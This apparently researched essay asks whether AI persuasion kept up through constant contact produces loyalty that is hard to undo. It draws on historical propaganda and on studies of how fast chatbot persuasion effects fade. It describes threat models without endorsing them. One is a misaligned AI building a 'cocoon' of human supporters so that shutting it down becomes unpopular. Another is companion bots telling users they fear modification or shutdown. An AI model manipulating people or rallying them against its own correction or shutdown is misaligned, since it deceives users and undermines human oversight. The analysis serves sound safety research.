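# AI persuasion sustained by constant personal contact, and whether it can be undone

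## What is the worry, and what would count as undoing it?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns single conversations, in which a volunteer rates an opinion, talks with a chatbot for a few minutes, and rates the opinion again. Outside the laboratory, contact rarely ends after one conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 700 million people using ChatGPT every week. An AI that has changed someone's mind can talk to them again the next day, and continue for years.

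A chatbot can keep talking with one person and respond to each doubt as they type it. No human propagandist has had this kind of access. A speaker addresses a crowd and leaves, and a newspaper prints the same page for every reader. Constant contact here means frequent, continuing, individually adapted conversation between an AI and a person it has persuaded. A more technical name would be "continuous personalised reinforcement", where "reinforcement" means repeated support for a belief, not the AI training method called reinforcement learning. The open question is whether constant contact makes loyalty to an AI, or to a cause it promotes, harder to undo than the loyalty that parties, churches and states won by older means.

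No experiment has tested that claim as a whole. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which each participant discussed one topic with one model over four weeks. Even that length is unusual, since studies in the field more often measure attitude change immediately after a single exposure.

### An AI that needs supporters

In the starkest version of the worry, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users do not share, plans well and understands people well but cannot yet take power by force. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, considers what such an AI would do. It runs in a handful of large data centres, so people can switch it off, and they would have good reason to if it openly tried to seize infrastructure. The post argues that the AI would do better to make a shutdown unpopular first. It would gather support in small,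 low-risk steps until switching it off meant overriding a large movement of citizens. This layer of human support is the "cocoon". Some people would join out of devotion, others for economic gain or because they expected the AI to win anyway, and the AI would shape its messages so that each group could find its own meaning in them.

The same threat could arise without a scheming AI. A reader of the revised version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* objected that an AI company might do the same thing on purpose to turn public opinion in its favour, and the post's author agreed. The experience would be much the same for the person being persuaded.

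Such a plan requires the AI to keep supporters as well as win them. Three kinds of product could give it constant contact with them.

A companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, and it adds to AI persuasion mainly through the time people spend with it. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) described a "companion bot" built around one individual. In that scenario, about half of users have formed an emotional bond with the bot after some months and want to keep talking to it. The bot then affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that whoever runs it decides what the opinions are. Time spent with the bot may matter more than personalisation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that surveyed users daily, found that sustained exposure did more than personalisation to make an AI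 seem competent, useful and close. These results concern how people feel about the AI, and people can feel close to it without adopting its politics.

A feed is the stream of posts, videos and news that an algorithm picks for each user. It can protect a belief without containing any false statements, by leaving out whatever would disturb that belief. This can make doubts less likely to arise, although a feed on its own cannot answer them. In the scenario that Barnes considered most likely, governments mostly avoid having chatbots take sides on controversial issues and instead filter the information around people. One commenter under her post thought that even this scenario gave chatbots too large a part. The commenter argued that if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, ideologies with access to the tools would spread and harden without any artificial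 friends.

An assistant can persuade by giving advice its user trusts. Barnes imagined one that is reliably right about daily matters its user can check, so the user also relies on it where checking is impossible, and eventually reads the news in its summaries. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* similarly describes an AI that persuades without being pushy. Trusting it would really be in the user's interest, and the user would struggle to notice the few things that were off. An experiment offers some support for this. Jones and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not learn it, the wrong adviser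 persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the accurate one. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. Answering physics and probability puzzles over five short chats is very different from changing one's convictions, although people who discuss their convictions with an AI also aren't told the correct answer afterwards.

### Why persuasion need not last to have lasting effects

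Barnes began from premises that a sceptic would accept. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's mind about important things. The record of quick persuasion fits this. Canvassing in the United States seems to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Deliberate attempts at mind control, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little.

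Her argument avoids all this because it doesn't require an AI to change anyone's mind permanently in one conversation. To gain long-term influence, the AI only needs people to trust it above other sources of advice and "return to engaging with the persuasive entity before the effect wears off". Even if each conversation has only a weak, short-lived effect, the next one can restore the view after it slips a little. Only the trust and the habit of returning have to persist, and companies already try to cultivate both in ordinary products for commercial reasons.

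The other half of the argument concerns time, which is scarce in human persuasion. A canvasser gets a few minutes on a doorstep, and there are never enough canvassers. Friends and partners get thousands of hours with someone, and Barnes thought their influence was probably much larger than that of any campaign, though she admitted that data on it are hard to find. So she suggested an opinionated, charismatic spouse as the right comparison for AI persuasion. The comparison is a guess about an effect that nobody has measured well. The AI case is also worse in a way the comparison leaves out, because one operator could set the opinions of a great many such "spouses" at once.

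Regular contact would also help the AI learn to persuade. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute practice conversations at $20 an hour. But such training rewards what people say right after a conversation, which may differ from what they believe a month later or are willing to act on. She noted that this longer-term information becomes much easier to collect once people talk to AI systems routinely.

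She put low odds on all this: 30% for the companion, 30% for the assistant, and 15% for what she called "highly competent persuasion". She described these figures as "very made-up numbers". They were her odds that each technology would become feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI systems could carry out long-range strategic plans. After that point, she thought, persuasion would be just one tool among many for a system seeking power. She also thought the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures, though she allowed that a quarter of those failures might involve society-wide persuasion. Her odds concern when the technology might become feasible, so they are not direct evidence about whether the people it persuades could be won back.

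Under her definition of highly competent persuasion, a person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and show them fake videos. With a probability of one half, they come away trusting it more than other sources, now and "for the next few days", unless some other system persuades them otherwise. So even the strongest case she considered lasts a few days, and another system can undo it if it is persuasive enough.

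### Reasons to expect less

A year earlier, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) took a calmer view. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve along with them. He still expected persuasion to gain enough of an advantage to make societies somewhat worse at working out what is true, but not massively so. If he is right, someone persuaded by one AI will usually have access to other capable AI systems, some of which would argue the other side. Much then depends on whether that person consults them.

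Barnes gave a reason to think many would not. People might use these systems on themselves, for instance by talking to a virtual preacher who helps them keep their faith. They might also fear manipulation by other people's AI, and shut out unfamiliar sources for themselves and their children. Such defences protect whatever a person already believes, including beliefs an AI gave them.

The cocoon scenario rests on narrower assumptions. It needs a long period in which AI is good at influencing people but still unable to seize infrastructure safely, and it works best if one AI is far ahead of the rest. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes itself as "very uncertain". Its 2025 scores, on a scale where ten most favours the threat, are three for the planning ability of then-current systems, three for their influence, and two for the dominance of any single AI. The planning score is now the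 most out of date. A later version adds that some 25 to 30% of the public take up fanatical beliefs with little resistance, but supports this only with an appeal to history, not data. Both versions also say that repeated exposure can manipulate a sizable minority "into and out of" strong beliefs. People who change their beliefs that easily are unlikely to form a lasting movement unless something keeps the next persuader away from them.

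*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, records a disagreement about whether societies can resist persuasion. One side held that people adapt to new tricks, and that a society, unlike a computer, reacts while someone is breaking into it. The post answers that Lenin and Hitler succeeded anyway, and that an AI could back several ambitious humans and drop the ones who failed. It also concedes that religions have always found it hard to convert adults, because adults already hold competing beliefs. The same obstacle might make a conversion hard to undo, since the old belief would then have to displace the new one.

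The most thorough sceptics doubt that anyone, human or machine, reliably manipulates people in short encounters. Asking for a small favour before a large one explains only two or three per cent of the variation in who complies, and the measured effects of political advertising are tiny. These sceptics think chatbots use old techniques more persistently and on a larger scale, and that researchers should study long dependence on a companion. This is a good reply to stories of instant brainwashing, but a much weaker one to Barnes, who agrees about short encounters and bases the argument on long ones, where the evidence is thinnest.

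### Four ways back

Suppose an AI has persuaded someone and stays in touch with them. Undoing its influence would mean returning that person to roughly the views they would hold if the AI had never talked to them. This could happen in four ways, and constant contact affects each one differently.

The new view may fade on its own as people forget the arguments and turn to other concerns. Barnes's returning user interrupts this process. Researchers track fading by measuring retention, the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable at a later date. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), retention was 14% after a median of ten months.

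A friend, a newspaper or another AI may talk the person out of the view, which is called counter-persuasion. But an AI in constant contact could answer their objections the same evening, or prepare the person for them in advance. In the cocoon story, the more sophisticated followers have arguments ready against anyone who tries to "de-convert" them.

Someone else may remove the source, as when a company retires a model or a state orders a service to close. This affects every user at once and does not require anyone to change their mind. Users may resist it, since some already grieve when a company replaces a model they are attached to. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, companies exploit this attachment by having AI companions tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

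The person may also end the contact by choice, but that requires a motive, such as doubt, boredom or embarrassment, and a loyal supporter has few of these. Even people who no longer share the assistant's opinions may keep using it because it manages their services and personal information and would be a nuisance to give up.

Constant contact may produce a maintained effect, which lasts only while the source keeps renewing it, or a durable one, which remains after the source has gone. The two can look identical while the contact continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weekly conversation moves a person 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that half of any accumulated shift disappears in the following week. After a couple of months the shift settles at about 20 points just after each conversation and 10 just before the next. A survey would then find a strong and stable conviction.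 But if the conversations stopped, little more than one point would be left four weeks later, whereas a durable shift of 20 points would remain in full. A study therefore has to interrupt the contact to tell the two effects apart, because it cannot do so by measuring people who are still using the AI.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, drew a related distinction between three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along outwardly and keeps any disagreement private. In identification, they adopt a view because of their tie to someone they like and respect. In internalisation, the view becomes part of their own beliefs and values. Kelman later applied the scheme to long-term relationships, including psychotherapy. A companion's influence looks most like identification, so the view would depend on the relationship and be a maintained effect. An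 assistant that gives its user good reasons might bring about internalisation, in which case switching the assistant off would not undo the change.

Almost all of the evidence concerns attitudes. Loyalty goes further, because it is a settled readiness to side with the AI or its cause and to act for it. Someone can agree in a survey that a certain AI should stay switched on and still do nothing when the government moves to switch it off. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults for about seven minutes about a real petition. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated.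 Giving people information shifted their opinions but was not especially effective at getting them to act. Further analysis suggested that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

An AI that needed supporters would then have two separate jobs, persuading people who are unconvinced and getting those who already agree to act, and constant contact gives it time for both. But signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to take part. The supporters in the cocoon scenario would have to stand by an AI when doing so required a sacrifice, perhaps against their families' advice.

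## What held people's loyalty in earlier mass persuasion?

Twentieth-century parties and states won supporters who made real sacrifices for them, sometimes against their families' wishes. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, two sociologists at Columbia University, thought radio, film and the popular press had achieved much less on their own than many observers at the time believed. Their 1948 essay, reprinted in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960), argues that propaganda for a social cause needs at least one of three conditions to be effective: the propagandist has a monopoly of the media, steers attitudes that people already hold, or backs up the media messages with face-to-face contact.

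### Monopoly, steering and personal contact

Monopoly here means only that nobody in the media argues back. A dictatorship gets a monopoly by shutting its opponents out, but one can also arise without force. During the Second World War the American government used radio to keep up support for the war, and Lazarsfeld and Merton attributed much of its success to the near absence of opposing propaganda. They also gave the example of Kate Smith, a radio entertainer whom millions of women could picture as a hard-working mother who knew how to run a home on $1,500 a year. She was unmarried and had a six-figure income, but none of her competitors questioned her image. In an election, by contrast, each party's propaganda largely cancels out the other's. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought the vote would probably be much the same if both parties stopped campaigning in the media. Later studies found that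 the effects of campaign advertising mostly faded within days or weeks, which is a separate reason to expect little from it.

Lazarsfeld and Merton called the second condition "canalization", meaning the directing of habits or attitudes people already have. In their example, people who have brushed their teeth since childhood hardly care which brand of toothbrush they use, so an advertiser can win them over without changing anything important to them. They argued that it was a mistake to infer from the success of advertising that propaganda could change deep-rooted attitudes. Much of the propaganda against racial prejudice in their day seemed to have had little effect, and they saw little evidence that the mass media had ever changed basic attitudes.

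A study of the 1940 presidential campaign shows one reason for this. Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the campaign. In its last twelve days, only about half had heard even one of five major political talks on the radio, and about half had read a front-page campaign story the day before their interview. The heavy listeners were mostly also the heavy readers, and they tended to have made up their minds already. The propaganda was most likely to reach "the people least susceptible to such changes", in the words of the extract in Schramm's collection. A campaign like this converts few people, though it may help a party keep the supporters it has.

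The third condition was personal contact. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, built a large political following in the 1930s with talks on a national radio network. Lazarsfeld and Merton did not think the talks explained his success. Local organisations arranged for members to listen to him and then discuss his views in small groups, and the movement also gave out newspapers and pamphlets. Members heard their neighbours agree with what they had just heard on the radio, which had what Lazarsfeld and Merton called a "clinching effect". The broadcasts in turn helped local organisers, who only had to get people to the radio and did not have to explain the doctrine themselves. Hearing their leader on a national network also assured people in these small groups that they belonged to something important.

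This third condition was the expensive one. A broadcast to a million listeners costs little more than a broadcast to a thousand, but every discussion group needs its own room and organiser, and takes up an evening of everyone's time. Lazarsfeld and Merton observed that groups at the centre of power had the money for this, while groups that wanted to change society seldom did. The three conditions also rarely came together for any cause that challenged the existing order, so they concluded that the media mostly kept society as it was.

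Their essay argues from cases, and its claim is hard to refute because almost any successful movement will turn out to have met at least one of three such broad conditions. But the claim does usefully predict that broadcasts alone should not hold people's loyalty for long once someone else controls the transmitter.

### German radio under two governments

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places that had good radio reception with places that did not. Reception depended partly on transmitter locations and terrain, which had little to do with local politics. This makes the comparison closer to an experiment than one between people who chose to buy a radio and people who did not.

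In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the democratic government broadcast political news favourable to itself on the radio, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party used the radio in its campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete. Adena and colleagues found that the effect of radio had reversed by election day, about five weeks after Hitler took office, even though the Weimar government had had years to build up its advantage among listeners.

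The Weimar study does not establish that the effect lasted only as long as the friendly messages continued. Those messages stopped just as the hostile ones began, so the study cannot show whether the effect would have faded without any opposition. It also compares places, not individuals. Some of the swing may have come from people who had not voted before, and vote totals cannot show whether a particular listener changed their mind twice. The Nazis were arresting opponents during those weeks, although they did so in places with poor reception too.

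The later results fit the essay's second condition surprisingly well. As the Nazis consolidated their rule, radio helped them recruit party members and later encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long local history and backfired where it had historically been weak. Although the regime had a complete monopoly of broadcasting by then, it could not simply create antisemitism where there had been none.

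### What personal contact took to staff

Lazarsfeld and Merton thought the media played only a supporting part in the Nazis' success, supplementing organised violence, rewards for conforming and local centres of indoctrination. Block wardens, party members who each looked after some 40 to 60 households, handled much of the everyday contact. They collected contributions, passed on the party's messages and noticed who had not hung out a flag. At 50 households per warden, a country of 20 million households would need 400,000 wardens, plus the officials who supervise them.

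The Soviet Union faced the same problem with fewer radios and fewer people who could read. By 1933 it had 55,000 reading rooms and clubs, where local activists discussed the newspapers with ordinary readers. Few homes had a radio, so people often listened together and talked about what they had heard. The organisers did not think it was enough for people to take in propaganda by themselves.

*Brainwashing*, a 1960 paper by Schein, describes how the Chinese Communist Party set up study groups, averaging 10 to 12 members, in villages, schools, factories, farms and prisons. A group read a text or heard a lecture, and then each member worked out how it applied to their own life. The party expected members to voice doubts. When someone did, all the others had to argue for the official view, and the discussion went on until everyone agreed. Of all the older methods, this is the closest to an AI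 that answers each doubt as it arises.

The groups also used a form of personalisation. Every member wrote a detailed autobiography, or dictated one to a scribe if they could not write. The group then searched it for the experiences that had given the person ideas the group considered wrong. Meeting repeatedly with the same people made it hard for members to hide what they really thought.

All this took an enormous amount of labour. The party boasted that in special campaigns it could mobilise 15% of the population to work on the other 85%, or one propagandist for every five or six people. Schein took this figure from another scholar's account, and it describes short campaigns. Even a fraction of that workforce would be far more than a party could muster without control of a state.

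The results were uneven. Almost every visitor noticed how alike people looked, spoke and acted, and Schein thought the idealistic message had strongly impressed serious young people. But defectors reported that many groups only went through the motions, and when Mao invited criticism in the "Hundred Flowers" campaign, he got a burst of it. Much of what the visitors saw was probably compliance, in Kelman's sense. Open disagreement would have been dangerous, because the party made each citizen responsible for several others and for reporting any deviation. The Chinese case therefore cannot show how much the conversations would have achieved without the threats behind them.

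### Prisoners who went home

One way to tell conviction from compliance is to look at what people believe after they leave. The stories of Westerners who left gave rise to the popular idea of brainwashing, which mixes up two groups who had very different experiences.

The larger group was several thousand United Nations soldiers, many of them American, whom the Chinese held prisoner during the Korean War. Some made broadcasts praising the Chinese Communists, signed peace petitions or confessed to germ warfare. Estimates of how many collaborated run from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. Schein, who had interviewed returning prisoners as an army psychologist, found "virtually none" of the ideological conversion that many people later assumed the men had undergone and then recovered from at home.

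The camps instead worked by breaking up the prisoners' own society. The Chinese removed the officers and sergeants, banned activities they had not organised, and let the men know that informers were reporting even their private conversations. They held back letters from home unless the news was bad or harmless. Prisoners who cooperated got more food, fruit or cigarettes, which mattered a great deal in the first winter, when conditions were worst and more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months. Most of the men withdrew into themselves and did what they had to do to survive. Daily lectures made little difference, and some were absurd, including one that told Americans that very few of them owned cars.

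The second group was much smaller. Between 1950 and 1956 the Chinese imprisoned American and European missionaries, students, doctors and businessmen on the mainland, and perhaps 50 of them went through the full programme of "thought reform". The authorities put a prisoner in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who had already begun to reform and who believed he was guilty. These cellmates argued with him, humiliated him and demanded a confession, day and night, for weeks or months. If he was in manacles, he needed their help to eat. Eventually some prisoners came to see their cellmates as sincere and began to judge their own lives by their cellmates' standards. One described his cell as "a sort of home". On release, a few told astonished reporters in Hong Kong that they really had been spies and that the Chinese had treated them leniently.

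Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied 15 people from this second group, including some who had resisted, and followed up three to five years after the experience. In one pattern, people held the new beliefs without connecting them to their old ones. They recited Communist phrases when they were released, but began to reconsider within a few weeks to a year. They could now check what they had learned in prison, and saw that it clashed with their other beliefs. Some became bitterly hostile to the Communists for what they had been made to say.

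A very few kept their new outlook. Some of them seemed at peace with it, because it had settled an older conflict about who they were or what they valued. Others alternated between seeing prison as a kind of therapy and as a horror. Schein and colleagues predicted that the outcome for these people would depend on the relationships they formed at home. Someone who found friends with similar values, such as unselfishness or work for a larger cause, could keep what they had learned.

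That was a prediction, and 15 hand-picked cases could not confirm it. The former prisoners also lost their cellmates, regained their families and newspapers, and entered a country where Communist views could ruin a person. Coming home ended the pressure and, at the same time, exposed them to about as much counter-persuasion as a free society can produce. The evidence better shows how little of the soldiers' cooperation had ever been belief, and how quickly a belief with nothing to support it can collapse. It does not establish that beliefs acquired under intense personal pressure always collapse when the pressure ends.

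### Graduates who chose their company

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed a group whose new views lasted. In 1935 he began measuring the political attitudes of students at Bennington College, a new, experimental women's college in rural Vermont. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative families, while many teachers were liberals who supported Roosevelt's New Deal. The college was small and isolated, and liberal views carried prestige there, though nobody punished students for disagreeing. When Newcomb asked students which classmates would best represent the college, they tended to name the less conservative ones. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of students in their last two years.

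When these women left college, they lost the teachers and classmates who had influenced them, and many returned to the social world of their parents. If the college's effect had depended only on continued contact, it should have worn off. Newcomb and his colleagues interviewed many of them again around 1960, more than twenty years later. About 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon, roughly twice the share the researchers would have expected among women of the same background. When the group was interviewed again in the 1980s, they were still well to the left of comparable women.

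Newcomb explained that the women had chosen surroundings that suited their new views. They tended to marry men and make friends who shared their politics, while those who had drifted back towards conservatism had more often married conservative husbands. The college's influence lasted after the women left, but their views may still have needed social support, which their husbands and friends now provided.

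Newcomb's studies cannot prove this, because the women chose their own husbands. The most committed liberals may have been the most likely to marry liberals, and might have stayed liberal whomever they married. Their age may also explain why their views lasted. The students were forming their first adult political views, which tend to be stable afterwards whatever their source. Party loyalty in particular is among the most stable attitudes that long-running surveys have measured. If talking to an AI changed a middle-aged person's opinions, the new opinions might be much less stable.

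### Cheap contact without the rest

An AI would remove the expense that stopped most movements from using personal contact, because a chatbot needs no block wardens, reading rooms or evening meetings. It can also supply skill, which was scarcer than labour. Schein thought that the results of thought reform varied with the ability of the officials in charge, and almost all the successful cases among Western prisoners came from a single prison in Peking, where the staff were more skilled and more motivated. A company can give every user the same model, whereas no party could send its best persuader to every village.

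Radio had a small part of this advantage. In Erie County, voters named radio as their most important source about 50% more often than newspapers. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet thought this was partly because radio gave listeners a sense of personal access, more like meeting the candidate. But listeners could not answer back, and a candidate had to give everyone the same speech. An AI can find out what each user already cares about and present its cause as a way to serve that concern. This would be canalisation one person at a time, and it would avoid the German broadcasters' problem that a message that worked in one town put people off in another.

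Most AI systems, however, could not cut someone's rations or have them arrested for an incorrect opinion, so they would get less of the outward conformity that impressed visitors to China. The loyalty they did win need not be weaker. Force produced much of the cooperation that ended when the prisoners went home, and it left some of them with a lasting hatred of their captors. A person who chose to talk to an AI and enjoyed it would not have this reason to resent it.

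An assistant's lack of a real community is probably more of a handicap. In the Chinese cells, the new member faced several people who all held the same view, and Schein considered such unanimity almost impossible to resist. It is much harder to dismiss three or more people who seem to have reached the same conclusion independently than to dismiss one or two. An assistant is one voice, and its users know that. The Bennington graduates' husbands and friends also went on supporting a view for decades after its original source had dropped out of the women's lives, which an assistant could not do once its service had closed.

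An AI could get round this by introducing its supporters to one another. Father Coughlin's movement grew from a similar combination of a central voice and local groups that met without him. An assistant could easily suggest a meeting, a forum or a friend, and the groups could carry on if someone switched the assistant off. Judging by the historical evidence, this would do more to make loyalty last than another year of private conversation, although no study has compared the two.

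Control of every channel is the hardest thing for an AI to obtain in an open society. Its users also hear from relatives, colleagues, television and other companies' chatbots, and Lazarsfeld and Merton would expect much of the competing persuasion to cancel out, but only for people who hear more than one side. Someone who takes nearly every question to one trusted assistant could come close to what the two sociologists called a "psychological monopoly", even in a country with a free press. That person's own habits can shut out the other side, which the German government needed a chancellor's powers to do on the radio.

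## How fast does AI persuasion fade after one conversation?

To judge what constant contact adds, we first need to know how much of a change in opinion remains after one conversation with an AI and no further contact. If most of the change lasted for years anyway, further contact would have little to preserve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up so far, with people's opinions measured again up to ten months after the conversation.

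### Ten months after the conversation

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In the three that measured attitudes, a human or an AI argued for one of ten British policy proposals, and participants rated that proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' ratings afterwards.

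The human persuaders were unusually skilled. They included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 people, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 percentage points (pp) further than the debaters and 5.9 pp further than the canvassers. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

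The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims. These results don't prove that each extra claim persuades, because a long list of arguments may simply look like a strong case.

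According to a long-standing theory in psychology, attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. Someone who receives 300 words at a time has little opportunity to think of objections, so one might expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 rated their policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, retaining 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, retaining 5%, and was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', but it may not have faded more slowly either. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or roughly 3 to 26% of the original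 effect, and the humans' retention could also be as high as 26%.

Participants could return for several sessions and averaged about four conversations each, generally on different policies. The 14% is therefore what remained of the effect of one conversation about one policy, among people who had talked to persuaders several times. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up.

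The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. This time they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

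### Where most of the fading happens

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues re-surveyed British adults about a month after GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had tried to persuade them. They counted only people who had answered both surveys. In the participants' first conversations, which covered ten policies, the effect fell from 8.8 pp to 3.2 pp, so 36% of it remained. In a second set of conversations, which covered a much wider range of issues, it fell from 9.0 pp to 3.8 pp, so 42% remained.

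Some participants instead read a single 200-word message written by the same model. It moved them by 6.1 pp at first and still had an effect of 3.0 pp after a month. Over that month, the conversation's advantage over the message shrank from almost 3 pp to about 0.2 pp. The one-month figures have wide margins of error, so the true advantage could be somewhat larger. Even so, this counts against the idea that a single conversation has an especially lasting effect because the AI can respond to the person.

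Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), studied the 2024 American presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from strong support for Kamala Harris to strong support for Donald Trump, then talked for about eight minutes with an AI that argued for one of the two. More than a month later, about a third of the change remained. Each point a person moved immediately after the conversation went with a 0.34-point difference from their starting position at the follow-up. The immediate gap between people who talked to the pro-Harris AI and those who talked to the pro-Trump AI was only about 2.4 points by the same calculation, so about 0.8 points remained.

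Retention was higher in a study of immigration policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Anthropic's Claude argue that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents. Of 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered again after five weeks. The chatbot's effect on a five-point scale had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 points, so 57% of it remained.

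In an experiment on moral judgements, the effect had not faded after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts the person had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of those rated below it. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the acts again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the follow-up.

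Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but ratings of other acts, which participants had not discussed in moral terms, also drifted down. Subtracting this drift leaves a shift towards leniency of 0.47 points on both occasions. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The experiment included only 47 people and lasted two weeks, so it is weak evidence that changes in moral views last longer than changes in political ones. An overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared by the follow-up.

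*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, argued with them about free trade and a legal market in kidneys. All four kinds of argument it used shifted attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only arguments in the form of a story still had an effect, although a change remained after eighteen weeks when all the arguments were taken together. In a second experiment, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference.

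The table lists the results in order of delay. The effects are in percentage points unless it gives another unit.

| Source and persuader | Delay | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues: AI arguing for leniency | 14–16 days | 0.47 points on a 9-point scale | 0.47 points | about 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: AI, first conversation | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
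| Hackenburg and colleagues: AI, second conversation | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: written AI message | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues: AI arguing for a candidate | over 1 month | about 2.4 | about 0.8 | 34% |
| Chen and colleagues: AI | 5 weeks | 0.36 points on a 5-point scale | 0.21 points | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues: video of a human | 5 weeks | 0.35 points on a 5-point scale | 0.20 points | 56% |
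| Sheen: AI | 18 weeks | attitudes shifted | some change remained | – |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: AI, donations | about 4.5 months | 21.3 pence of £1 | not detectable | – |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: AI, attitudes | median 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: humans, attitudes | median 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) | 5% |

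For political attitudes, between a third and somewhat over half of the effect remains after about a month, and about a seventh remains after ten months. The rate of decline slows over time. If people lost the same share of what remained every month, 42% retention after one month would fall to 18% after two months and less than 0.02% after ten, far below the observed 14%.

A better description is that most of the change disappears within weeks while a small part hardly fades. If the 14% is permanent and only the other 86% fades, the temporary part would have to halve every two to three weeks to leave 36 to 42% in total after a month. This is a rough estimate, because it combines studies with different models and issues, and nobody knows whether the 14% is permanent. But it suggests that one conversation has a small durable effect and a much larger one that would need renewing within weeks.

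### Advertisements and doorstep conversations

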